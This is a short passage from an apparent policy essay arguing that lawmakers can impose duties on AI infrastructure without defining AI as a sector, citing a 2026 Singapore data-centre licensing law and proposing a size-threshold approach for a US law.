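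Legislators can set duties without deciding whether AI is a sector. Singapore passed a law in October 2026 that will require about two-thirds of its 70 data centres to hold licences and follow rules on security and resilience. Fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). A US law could likewise set a size threshold and apply to any building above it, whoever owns the chips inside.
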